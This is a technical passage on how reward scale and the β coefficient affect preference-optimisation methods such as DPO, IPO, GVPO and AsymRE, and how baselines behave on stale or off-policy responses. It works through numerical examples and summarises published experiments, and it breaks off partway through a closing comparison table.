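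The log should record raw rewards as well as rescaled ones, because standardised rewards have a mean near 0 and a spread near 1 regardless of how training is going. It should separate the reward spread within prompts from the spread between them, and include the share of groups with no spread, the share of clipped rewards and the largest advantage. If the code divides the reward but not the KL penalty, the KL coefficient in the reward model's original units is β times the divisor, which is also worth plotting. If this product falls while the KL divergence rises, the rescaling may be causing the policy to move away from the reference.

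## Setting the scale in DPO

The trainer chooses the units of the reward in policy-gradient training, but in DPO the preference labels determine them, because the gap between two responses' rewards has to match the log-odds that one is preferred to the other.

The coefficient β converts this gap into a change in the policy's probabilities. Let Δ be the log-ratio margin between two responses:

Δ = log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

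The implicit rewards differ by βΔ, and the DPO loss is lowest when βΔ equals the log-odds of the preference. In the two-answer example, the log-odds are 1, so the loss is lowest at a margin Δ of 10 for β = 0.1 and 2 for β = 0.5.

The conversion also depends on how consistent the judges are. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) divides the reward gap by a noise scale s before applying the logistic function, with a larger s for less consistent judges. If λ is the KL coefficient in the original objective, DPO's β is λ/s, and the labels don't determine λ and s separately. Rewards of 110 and 100 with s = 10 give the same 73% probability of preferring the higher-reward response as rewards of 11 and 10 with s = 1.

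### When the reward scale returns

Many preference datasets get their labels from a reward model. If the higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred, multiplying every score by 10 changes no labels and has no effect on DPO. The scale does matter if the loss uses the size of the score gap.

One way to use the gap is a soft label, which is a probability q that the first response is better. The loss for a pair is then

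−q log σ(βΔ) − (1 − q) log σ(−βΔ),

and its derivative with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − q). If q is the logistic function of the score gap, the loss is lowest when βΔ equals that gap. Rescaling the scores therefore changes the optimal policy just as it does in policy-gradient training. Sampling hard labels from q has the same effect on average. A trainer who does either should check on held-out pairs that a score gap of 1 really corresponds to a 73% preference.

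Another way is to subtract a margin m inside the loss, −log σ(βΔ − m), so that a larger implicit reward gap βΔ is needed to reach the same loss. If the labels in the example still favour A 73% of the time, a margin of 1 raises the loss-minimising gap from 1 to 1.65, and a margin of 10 raises it to 10.5. Multiplying the margins by a constant therefore changes which policy minimises the loss.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that ratings are a poor source of margins because annotators who agree on the better response can still give inconsistent scores. They instead ask which of two preferences is stronger, and use the implicit reward gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one. These margins had no upper limit, and the loss fluctuated and could explode. Chittepu and colleagues stabilised training by clipping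 the margins to a fixed range and computing them from a slowly moving average of the policy. The upper clipping limit is another scale the trainer has to choose.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose scores come from language models, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One variant classified held-out pairs about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. It beat DPO even when DPO used the dataset's own score differences as margins. But it gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues found that this shift can lower the quality of generated responses.

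### β as a factor in the gradient

With hard labels, β is the only scale left to set, but it has two effects. For a pair whose preferred response is y₁, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is

−βσ(−βΔ).

The β inside the logistic function determines how quickly the gradient fades as the margin grows. The β in front multiplies the whole gradient. The table shows the size of the derivative:

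| Log-ratio margin Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At the start of training every margin is zero and the derivative is β/2, so the larger β gives a gradient five times as strong. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 5, and at a margin of 10 the larger β gives a gradient one-eighth as strong. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same double effect for a related loss that uses length-normalised log-probabilities and no reference policy.

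Kruzhilov measured the consequences with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale gradients. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01. The initial gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2%, as the formula predicts. The final KL divergence from the reference policy was highest at an intermediate value, β = 0.002, even though a smaller β should let the policy move further. It was 0.83 per token there and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while at the smallest β the policy hardly moved.

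His explanation is that training effectively stops on a pair once the derivative falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Solving βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives the margin at which this happens:

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ.

If β is at most 2τ, the gradient is already below the tolerance at the start. As β increases, the margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006, which puts the peak near β = 0.003 for this set-up. He estimated τ from the same runs, so their agreement with the curve is more a description of the data than an independent test. Common values of β, which he gives as 0.01 to 0.2, lie above the peak, where lowering β moves the policy further.

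### Adam, the learning rate and the loss

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, largely cancels the factor β in front of the gradient. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and a constant β scales both equally. The cancellation is not exact because Adam adds a small constant ε to the denominator. Kruzhilov estimated that, for the Qwen model on UltraFeedback, ε halves the first updates only when β is as low as 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

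But Adam cannot change the relative weights of the pairs within a batch. A pair with a margin of 0 has 1.9 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 10 at β = 0.1, and 75 times the weight at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly or barely orders correctly, whichever optimiser the trainer uses. If all gradients shrink together during training, Adam's denominator eventually shrinks too, and the updates regain much of their size. Reducing the step size late in training then depends mainly on the learning-rate schedule.

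In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert recalls that developers needed surprisingly low learning rates to make DPO work. He also says that β sets the KL distance directly, because each step moves toward the exact solution for that β. His description applies to the optimum, but Kruzhilov's runs show that training can stop well short of it.

With plain gradient descent, a trainer can offset a smaller β with a higher learning rate, but this makes the loss misleading. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ, so halving β and doubling Δ leaves it unchanged. Kruzhilov compared β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 on UltraFeedback, with twice the learning rate for the smaller β. Validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares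 responses, differed by about 14 percentage points.

He proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting its starting value:

(1/β) log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

This version has the same minimum as DPO for any β above zero, but its derivative always starts at −1/2. Its value also falls visibly as the margin grows, even for a small β. With plain gradient descent, it is DPO with a different learning rate, so it shouldn't improve the final model. Across eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov found no statistically significant difference in benchmark scores. The benefit is that changing β no longer changes the initial step size. For trainers who keep the standard loss, Δ, KL divergence and win rate are better measures for comparing runs than the loss value.

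### Pairs with one certain label

Most preference datasets label each pair only once. The loss for such a pair, −log σ(βΔ), keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimises it. In the two-answer example, if the only label favours A, the optimal π(A) is 1 for every β. More labels help only if they disagree. With three labels, there is a 41% chance that all three favour the same answer, even though the true preference is only 73%.

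In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO's pull towards the reference policy weakens as preferences become more certain, and disappears when the labels are certain. In a simulation with three possible responses and one consistent label for each pair, DPO converged to a single response for every β they tried.

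A reward model trained on the same pairs has the same problem in principle, because only an infinite reward gap perfectly fits a label that is certain. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that practitioners regularise reward models, which makes them underfit the labels. The policy then receives finite rewards that the KL penalty can balance. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

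The fading gradient gives DPO some protection. Suppose the example has one label for A, a β of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 with plain gradient descent. The margin reaches 2, the correct value for a 73% preference, after about 110 steps. It grows to 6.3 after 1,000 steps and 11 after 10,000. The margin depends on when training stops, so the number of epochs is a second control on the distance from the reference policy. In a language model, conflicting labels on similar pairs can also hold margins down, because all pairs share the same parameters. A large model that trains for many epochs may still fit each label separately.

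### The squared loss of IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. Its reward is the probability that a response is preferred to a random response from the policy that generated the data. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the reward gap stays finite even when the labels are certain, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy.

Suppose both answers are equally common in the data and A always beats B. A then wins 75% of its comparisons, counting a comparison with another A as half a win, and B wins 25%. The reward gap is 0.5, and dividing by β gives a target margin of 1/(2β). IPO fits this target with a squared loss:

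(Δ − 1/(2β))².

The table compares the optimal probabilities of A under the two losses:

| β | DPO, 73% prefer A | DPO, all prefer A | IPO, 73% prefer A | IPO, all prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.512 |

With IPO, β controls the policy in both cases. But the same β gives different policies under the two losses, so a value tuned for DPO doesn't carry over to IPO.

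The step size doesn't carry over either, and it depends on how the code scales the loss. Kruzhilov uses the square above, whose initial derivative is −1/β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply the square by β, which makes the initial derivative −1. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss as (βΔ − 1/2)², with an initial derivative of −β. All three versions have the same minimum, but at β = 0.1 their first gradients are 10, 1 and 0.1 times the size of the gradient of Δ. Adam mostly compensates for this difference, but plain gradient descent doesn't, and a fixed limit on the gradient norm would clip the three versions very differently.

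Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses. Researchers have since applied it to language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, builds on IPO because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term.

Soft labels, like IPO, give a finite optimum. If the trainer treats every label as 90% reliable, the optimal implicit reward gap is log 9, or about 2.2. Soft labels keep the Bradley-Terry units but require an estimate of the labels' reliability.

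### Choosing or adapting β

Lambert says the best β depends on the model and the data, but considers β easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning. In their survey, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that lowering β generally improves performance up to a point. Below that point, the model assigned drastically different probabilities to a small set of tokens, and its performance collapsed.

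Within the safe range, β may matter little. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on half of UltraFeedback with AdamW and a low learning rate. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 36.2% at β = 0.1 and 36.8% at β = 0.01, a difference smaller than the standard error of 1 to 2 points. One possible reason is that the margins Δ stayed small. If βΔ is close to zero in both runs, every pair has nearly the same weight, and AdamW cancels the factor of β that multiplies the gradient.

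Other researchers let β vary. The survey describes β-DPO, which uses

β_new = β₀[1 + α(M − M₀)],

where M is the implicit reward margin, M₀ is a reference level and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Pairs with larger margins get a larger β, which holds the policy closer to the reference policy. Another method, ε-DPO, adjusts β for each pair by checking how the log-probability ratio responds to small changes in β. *MixDPO* (2026) treats the strength of preferences as a random quantity that varies across a population, instead of computing one value per batch or pair.

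Two methods vary β within a pair. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives each token its own β, which is smaller where the policy should be free to change more. *AdaDPO* (2026) uses separate coefficients for the preferred and the rejected response, so that the loss's derivatives with respect to their probabilities are equal in size. When the two coefficients differ, the soft value generally doesn't cancel, so the loss no longer follows from a single KL-regularised objective.

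Any improvement from an adaptive β is hard to interpret, because changing β for one pair also changes that pair's weight in the gradient. A method that raises β for some pairs might help only by giving them more weight. Using the same adaptive values in Kruzhilov's rescaled loss would remove the factor of β that multiplies the gradient. If the improvement remained, it would more likely come from the different target margins or the different rate at which gradients fade.

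### Preference variance

The trainer can also choose which prompts to train on. Low reward variance makes policy gradients vanish, and Guo and colleagues looked for a similar quantity for DPO. They define the preference variance of a prompt as

PVar(x) = Var[σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂))],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and y₁ and y₂ are independent samples from the current policy. It is zero if the model is indifferent between all responses and can't exceed 0.25. Their main theorem states that the DPO gradient for a prompt satisfies

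‖∇L(x)‖ ≤ C(x) · PVar(x)^(1/3),

where C(x) is proportional to β, the maximum response length and a bound on how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs.

The exponent comes from splitting the pairs into two groups. For pairs whose preference probability is within c of 1/2, the proof bounds the contribution by a multiple of c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs make up at most PVar/c² of the total. The sum of the two bounds is smallest when c is proportional to PVar^(1/3). Halving the bound therefore requires an eightfold reduction in preference variance.

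The theorem fails at the start of ordinary DPO training. All implicit rewards are then zero, so every preference probability is 1/2 and the preference variance is zero. The bound therefore implies a zero gradient. But in the two-answer example, half of all sampled pairs contain one A and one B, and judges favour A in 73% of those, so the expected step on the logit of A is 0.12β.

The gap arises because the proof assumes that the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from the same policy, which amounts to labelling them at random. Their average scores then cancel when all margins are zero. With informative labels, preferred responses differ systematically from rejected ones, so the average scores don't cancel. Letting the model label pairs according to its own implicit preferences wouldn't solve this, because the expected DPO gradient would then be zero throughout training.

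A corrected bound for the first step uses the variance of the judge's preferences. Let q be the probability that the judge prefers y₁, p the model's implicit probability, and s₁ and s₂ the scores of the two responses. For pairs sampled from the current policy, the expected DPO step is

β E[(q − p)(s₁ − s₂)].

At the start p = 1/2, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the length of this step to

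β √(Var q) · √(2E‖s‖²).

In the example, the limit is 0.12β, which equals the actual step. Later in training, the difference between q and p matters more than the variance of either. At the optimum, q equals p and the expected gradient is zero, even if the model has strong preferences.

Guo and colleagues in fact select prompts using something close to the variance of q. They sample five responses per prompt from the initial policy, score them with a separate reward model and compute the variance of σ(score difference). A second theorem relates this estimate to the DPO gradient, with added error terms. One of these is twice the largest difference between the implicit reward and the reward model's score. In the example, this term is 1 at the start of training, even after shifting the scores to 0.5 and −0.5. Preference variance can't exceed 0.25, so the theorem can't identify which prompts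 have small gradients at that point.

The estimate also depends on the reward scale again. The example has an estimated preference variance of 0.027 with scores of 11 and 10, and 0.125 with scores of 110 and 100. When score differences are small, the estimate is roughly one-eighth of the reward variance, so it ranks prompts almost as reward variance would. When they are very large, nearly every pair counts as a certain preference, and the ranking loses most of its information.

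In their experiments, Guo and colleagues trained on the half of the prompts with the highest estimated variance, a random half or the half with the lowest. They used the highest-scoring of the five responses as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

| Model | Dataset | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
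|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The direction of the differences is consistent, although some are within the standard error. Selecting high-variance prompts may help mostly by removing less reliable labels. Low-variance prompts have small score gaps, so a small error in the reward model can reverse their labels. Gradient size is probably not the main reason. With hard labels, DPO gives a score gap of 0.01 the same initial weight as a gap of 1, so low-variance prompts don't automatically have small gradients.

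Guo and colleagues also trained the Llama model on the original UltraFeedback pairs for only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance. This model had a 37.0% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, while a model trained on all the data peaked at 36.5%. The length-corrected rates were 34.3% and 32.5%. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's scores come from language models.

The half-point advantage is too small to show that the subset is better, but matching the full dataset with a tenth of the prompts is still a large saving. The reported comparison doesn't include a random 10% of prompts, so we can't tell whether selecting the prompts helped or a tenth of the training was already enough.

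## Training on responses from an older or different model

The argument for baselines so far assumes that the policy trains on its own fresh responses. Generating text is slow, so trainers often reuse a batch for several updates, let generation run ahead of training, or add responses from another model. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a small mismatch remains even without these practices, because the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token with the same parameters.

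### Why the baseline stops being neutral

Let μ be the policy that produced the data. A baseline b adds −b times the average score to the expected update, and the average score is zero only over the current policy's own samples. Suppose the stored responses are half A and half B, while the current policy gives A a probability of 0.8. The score is +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, so its average over the data is

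0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3.

Adding 10 to both rewards therefore shifts the expected update by −3, which moves the policy back towards the even split in the data. If the responses were sampled from the policy itself, the shift would be 10 × (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.

With rewards of 11 and 10, the expected update on this data is −2.9 + 0.3b. It is −2.9 with no baseline, −0.2 with a baseline of 9 and +0.25 with a baseline of 10.5, while the true gradient is 0.16. Whether the policy moves towards the better answer or away from it therefore depends on the baseline, and a larger batch doesn't help because the error is a bias. A critic's errors also bias the update on old samples, although on fresh samples they add only noise if λ = 1.

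The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by its importance weight, π(y|x)/μ(y|x). The weights here are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the weighted scores average 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0, so the baseline again leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But the weight of a long response is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than μ did, the weight is about 21,000, and a few such responses can dominate a batch.

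In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on stored solutions to school mathematics problems. With a tight limit on the gradient norm, full importance weights did as well as their own method, although the norm kept growing as the policy moved away from the data. But with a looser limit and data in which 60% of the solutions were wrong, training with full weights raised the model's share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%.

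With full importance weights w, the baseline still affects only the variance, but its best value changes when the responses come from another model. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, propose E[rw²]/E[w²], which they approximate by the mean reward plus twice the covariance between the reward and log w. They report 25–35% lower gradient variance. Their formula leaves out the norm of the score, so in the two-answer example it gives a baseline of 10.94, whereas 10.5 removes all the noise. They also apply the correction to GRPO, which clips its weights, so raising the baseline there changes the expected update as well as the variance.

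### What keeps the optimum in place

Cao and colleagues study when the optimal policy remains a stationary point of an off-policy update, meaning that the expected update there is zero. They consider updates that multiply each response's score by an advantage and a weight. The weight may depend on the whole response, but the baseline in the advantage may depend only on the prompt.

Without a KL penalty, training on responses from another model requires full importance weights, up to a constant factor for each prompt. Responses whose reward equals the baseline are exempt because their advantage is zero. An alternative that includes the penalty in the reward needs no weights, but its baseline must equal the soft value when the policy is optimal.

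The average KL-regularised return of a group of stored responses meets this condition. All returns are equal at the optimum (10.62 in the example at β = 1), so their average is the same whether the data are half A or 99% A. Using this average means the trainer doesn't have to compute the partition function.

This quantity, β log Z(x), cancels in DPO. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *GVPO++* that it cancels whenever the weights on the responses to a prompt sum to zero. DPO is the two-response case, with equal and opposite weights on the preferred and rejected responses. Subtracting a group's average return makes the weights sum to zero for any number of responses. A trainer does this to reduce noise when the samples are fresh, but the optimum depends on the subtraction when the samples are old and have no importance weights.

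The average has to include the penalty, but Online Policy Mirror Descent, a method from the developers of the Kimi models, subtracts only the mean reward and adds a squared penalty on log(π/π_old), where π_old is the policy that generated the responses. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, explain that the mean reward approximates the soft value when the penalty coefficient is large. At β = 1 in the example, the method subtracts 10.5 instead of 10.62, and the policy settles at π(A) = 0.71 instead of 0.73. This small error shrinks as β grows.

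An update can keep the optimum stationary and still differ from the true gradient elsewhere. At π(A) = 0.8 and β = 1, where the policy has overshot the optimum, the true gradient of the KL-regularised objective is −0.06, while the update on the evenly split data averages −0.10. With two answers, the average update and the true gradient always have the same sign, but with many answers they can point in quite different directions.

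The argument also assumes that the response alone determines the outcome. This matters for training agents, because a model may call a tool whose output is random. Returns at the optimum are then equal only on average over those outputs, and Cao and colleagues note that the optimal policy is generally no longer stationary.

### Group-variance objectives

Cao and colleagues show that the same update is also gradient descent, up to a factor of 2β, on the variance of the KL-regularised return across the stored responses to each prompt. This variance is the loss itself, not the noise in a gradient estimate. It reaches zero when all returns are equal, which is the condition for the optimum.

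Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, minimises this loss. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward and a bar for the average over a group, it is

½ Σᵢ [ (r̂ᵢ − r̂̄) − (rᵢ − r̄) ]².

Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL-regularised optimum is the only minimum of the expected loss whenever the data policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. A language model that samples from its full distribution meets this condition in theory, but most possible responses never appear in a finite dataset, and the loss doesn't constrain them directly.

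GVPO usually replaces the fixed reference policy with the previous version of the policy, so β limits how far the policy moves in each round, not its total distance from the original reference. If each round is solved exactly, the effective coefficient after n rounds is β/n. In the example with β = 1, one round takes π(A) from 0.5 to 0.73, and five rounds take it to 0.993.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with GVPO and, separately, with about eight rival methods. GVPO averaged 52.0% on five benchmarks, against 49.3% for GSPO, the best rival, and 46.7% for GRPO. The comparison supports GVPO as a training method, but it doesn't vary the age of the responses, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from GVPO's tolerance of old ones.

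### Clipped weights and the covariance

Most trainers neither use full importance weights nor rely on the KL penalty alone. They cap or clip the weights. This brings back the dependence on the reward level. If the trainer clips the weights in the example to between 0.8 and 1.2, A's weight falls from 1.6 to 1.2 and B's rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The weighted scores then average

0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.2,

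so adding 10 to both rewards shifts the expected update by −2.

Han and Hu suggest estimating a different quantity, the covariance between the reward and the weighted score:

Cov(r, f(w)s) = E[r f(w)s] − E[r] · E[f(w)s],

where f is the clipping function and the averages run over the data. A covariance doesn't change if we add a constant to one of its arguments, so the reward level has no effect. With full weights, or with fresh samples, the second term is zero and the covariance is the ordinary policy gradient. In the clipped example it is 0.22 for any reward level. The true gradient is 0.16, so a bias from clipping remains.

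When a trainer uses one weight per response, subtracting the group's mean reward gives this covariance, up to a factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. The advantages sum to zero, so any constant added to the weighted scores cancels, and centring the scores as well would not change the result.

PPO and GRPO usually weight each token separately. Clipping gives the weighted score a nonzero average at each point in a response, and this average depends on the text so far. The total of these averages therefore varies between responses, and subtracting the mean reward no longer removes its effect. The expected update then contains an extra term, the covariance between the reward and this total.

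The remedy is score centring, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026. At each token, the trainer computes the average weighted score over the vocabulary and subtracts it. This average is feasible to compute because the vocabulary is finite, unlike the same average over whole responses. Han and Hu recommend score centring whenever token weights are clipped. It makes the expected update independent of any constant baseline and works with a single response per prompt, but a baseline far from the best one still adds noise. Han and Hu's argument is mathematical and includes no experiments, so the size of the extra term in real training is an open question.

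Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that clipping helps mainly by limiting how far the policy moves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with stale responses. They removed the importance weights from GRPO but kept its clipping rule, which drops a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours. Removing the weights barely changed performance, but plain REINFORCE with a group mean and no clipping collapsed. A much wider clipping range sped up learning without harming stability, except when all the data came from the initial model.

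### Lowering the baseline on purpose

If a baseline changes the expected update, a trainer can adjust it to steer training. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the gradient of the data's average log-probability to the update. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same gradient, so lowering the baseline adds imitation of the stored responses, and raising it adds a push away from them.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) analyse training on another policy's responses in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AsymRE, uses the advantage r − V, the reward minus a baseline, with no importance weights and no KL penalty. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, they prove that training converges to a policy at least as good as the one that produced the data if V is below the data's mean reward. They also prove that if V equals or exceeds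 that mean, the policy generally collapses onto a single response, which need not be the best.

An example from Yao and colleagues shows how the policy can collapse onto the wrong answer. Three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data. With the mean reward of 0.58 as the baseline, the 0.8 answer gets a push of 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132, while the best answer gets only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 because it is rare in the data. The policy ends up always giving the 0.8 answer.

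The results below apply Arnal and colleagues' formula to this example. In each round, the policy trains to convergence and then generates new data.

| Baseline V | Share of the 0.8 answer after one round | Share of the best answer after one round | Rounds until the best answer leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (the mean) | 100% | 0% | never |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | never |
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% | 8 |
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 9 |
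| −1 | 68% | 13% | 18 |

In this case, training preserves the best answer only if the baseline V is below 0.4, so a baseline slightly below the mean is still too high. Lowering V much further slows learning, as Arnal and colleagues warn. The right value depends on how rare the best answers are, which the trainer doesn't know.

For language models, the AsymRE paper recommends subtracting each prompt's mean reward and then applying a negative shift. It tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and concluded that a conservatively low baseline is the right choice for old data. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later compared AsymRE with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, where AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. GRPO scored higher on the three competition sets, and AsymRE scored higher on the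 other four.

Cao and colleagues give a further reason to lower the baseline. With the group-average return as the baseline, their performance guarantee requires data that cover the behaviour of every policy that training could produce. With a slightly lower baseline, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. The imitation term makes training pessimistic about responses that the data cover poorly. In their theorem, the amount by which the baseline is lowered shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so the optimum moves only slightly when there is plenty of data.

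The papers write the shift with different signs:

| Source | Advantage | Change that adds imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | r − (mean + δV) | δV below 0 |
| Yao and colleagues | r − (mean − β), where β is the shift | β above 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | KL-regularised return − (mean − δ) | δ above 0 |
| Decugis and colleagues | r − (mean + δ) | δ below 0 |
| Le Roux and colleagues | r − c, with rewards of 1 and −1 | a lower c |

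Copying a positive δ from one paper into another's formula reverses its effect. Decugis and colleagues group the method they attribute to Arnal and colleagues with those that put more weight on failures, although Arnal and colleagues' 2025 paper recommends putting more weight on successes. In Decugis and colleagues' own programming experiments, extra weight on failures brought fast early gains, but the reward then declined and the answers became less varied. Extra weight on successes caused the policy's entropy to collapse.

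### Tapered weights and a higher baseline

Le Roux and colleagues reached a different recommendation because their method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), treats wrong responses differently. It gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of π/μ, capped at 1. Once the policy has made a wrong response unlikely, that response has almost no further influence. Without this taper, the loss can decrease without limit as the probability of a single wrong response approaches zero, and the resulting updates to shared parameters can damage the rest of the model's behaviour.

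For the version without weights, Le Roux and colleagues prove that a baseline of c adds −c times KL(μ ‖ π) to the loss, so a negative c pulls the policy towards the data and a positive c pushes it away. They conclude that stability generally requires a baseline as low as the lowest reward, whereas Arnal and colleagues need only a baseline below the mean. The results differ because Arnal and colleagues model the policy with a separate parameter for each response, so driving a bad answer's probability to zero doesn't harm the others.

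In the mathematics experiments, the model made one training pass through stored solutions. Unweighted REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, PPO stopped improving early, and DPO did better than both but stayed well below TOPR. On a harder set of competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the model's accuracy.

Le Roux and colleagues then varied c on two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% correct solutions and the other with 50%. They describe the baseline by the share of the total weight that falls on correct solutions:

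p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)],

where p is the actual share of correct solutions. TOPR did best when this effective share was 10–20% on both datasets. For the evenly split data, that means a c between 0.6 and 0.8, although the mean reward is 0. A baseline equal to the mean always gives an effective share of 50%, so the best baseline was above the mean in both cases.

This is the opposite of the advice for AsymRE, but the two results are compatible because the choice of baseline on old data depends on how the method weights failures. AsymRE keeps lowering the probability of wrong answers however unlikely they have become, so it needs a low baseline to limit the damage. TOPR's taper already limits this damage, so the trainer can use a higher baseline and learn more from mistakes.

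### Regressing reward differences

Another way to handle old responses is to compare them in pairs. Gao and colleagues introduced REBEL in 2024, and Flet-Berliac and colleagues published Contrastive Policy Gradient the same year. Yao and colleagues trace a squared loss for pairs of scored responses to both:

( r₁ − r₂ − βΔ )²,

where Δ is the log-ratio margin between the two responses, as in DPO. The loss asks the implicit reward gap to match the measured one. Its form resembles IPO's, but IPO sets the same target margin of 1/(2β) for every pair, while here the target is (r₁ − r₂)/β. Reaching that target for every pair gives the optimal policy of the original KL-regularised objective.

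A gradient-descent step on this loss moves the parameters in proportion to

2β (r₁ − r₂ − βΔ)(s₁ − s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. Apart from a factor of 4β, this is the leave-one-out gradient for two responses with the KL penalty in the reward, so it needs no separate baseline. On fresh samples, the step is an ordinary policy-gradient step. On old ones, it is a step in a regression whose minimum doesn't depend on how often each response appears, provided the data link all the responses through pairs and the policy can fit every gap.

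For example, at π(A) = 0.8 and β = 1, the margin is 1.39 and the reward gap is 1, so every pair of one A and one B pushes π(A) down towards the optimum of 0.73. With exact scores, this loss has zero gradient for every pair at the optimum. DPO would reach the same optimum, but its individual labels would still push π(A) in both directions there.

Yao and colleagues found that if the current policy serves as the reference, Δ starts at zero, and the first gradient step on this loss over all pairs in a group is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as its baseline. They derived this without assuming anything about where the responses came from. But if a trainer resets the reference after every step, βΔ never grows large enough to stop the update, and repeating this on fixed data leads to the 0.8 answer in the three-answer example. Fully minimising the pairwise loss with a fixed reference would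 instead multiply the odds of the best answer over the 0.8 answer by e^(0.2/β).

The same derivation shows how to drop or reweight responses. If a trainer discards some wrong answers, it has to recompute the mean reward from the remaining responses. Keeping the old mean gives the advantages a positive sum, which pushes the model to imitate the remaining responses. Yao and colleagues also tried a version that gives high-reward responses more weight without adjusting the mean. On mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached higher rewards than GRPO at a similar distance from the initial policy.

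Le Roux and colleagues left Contrastive Policy Gradient out of their comparison because they thought its baseline made it similar to DPO and IPO. It is similar in that adding the same constant to both responses' rewards doesn't change the loss. But its loss uses the size of the gap between the two rewards, so it depends on the reward scale, unlike DPO with hard labels.

### Which losses stay shift-invariant on old data

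The table applies the shift test to stored responses and includes Cao and colleagues' question about the optimum. "Group mean" is the mean over responses to the same prompt.

| Update | Sampled gradient unchanged by a reward shift | Expected gradient unchanged | Optimum stays stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, no weights | no | no | no |
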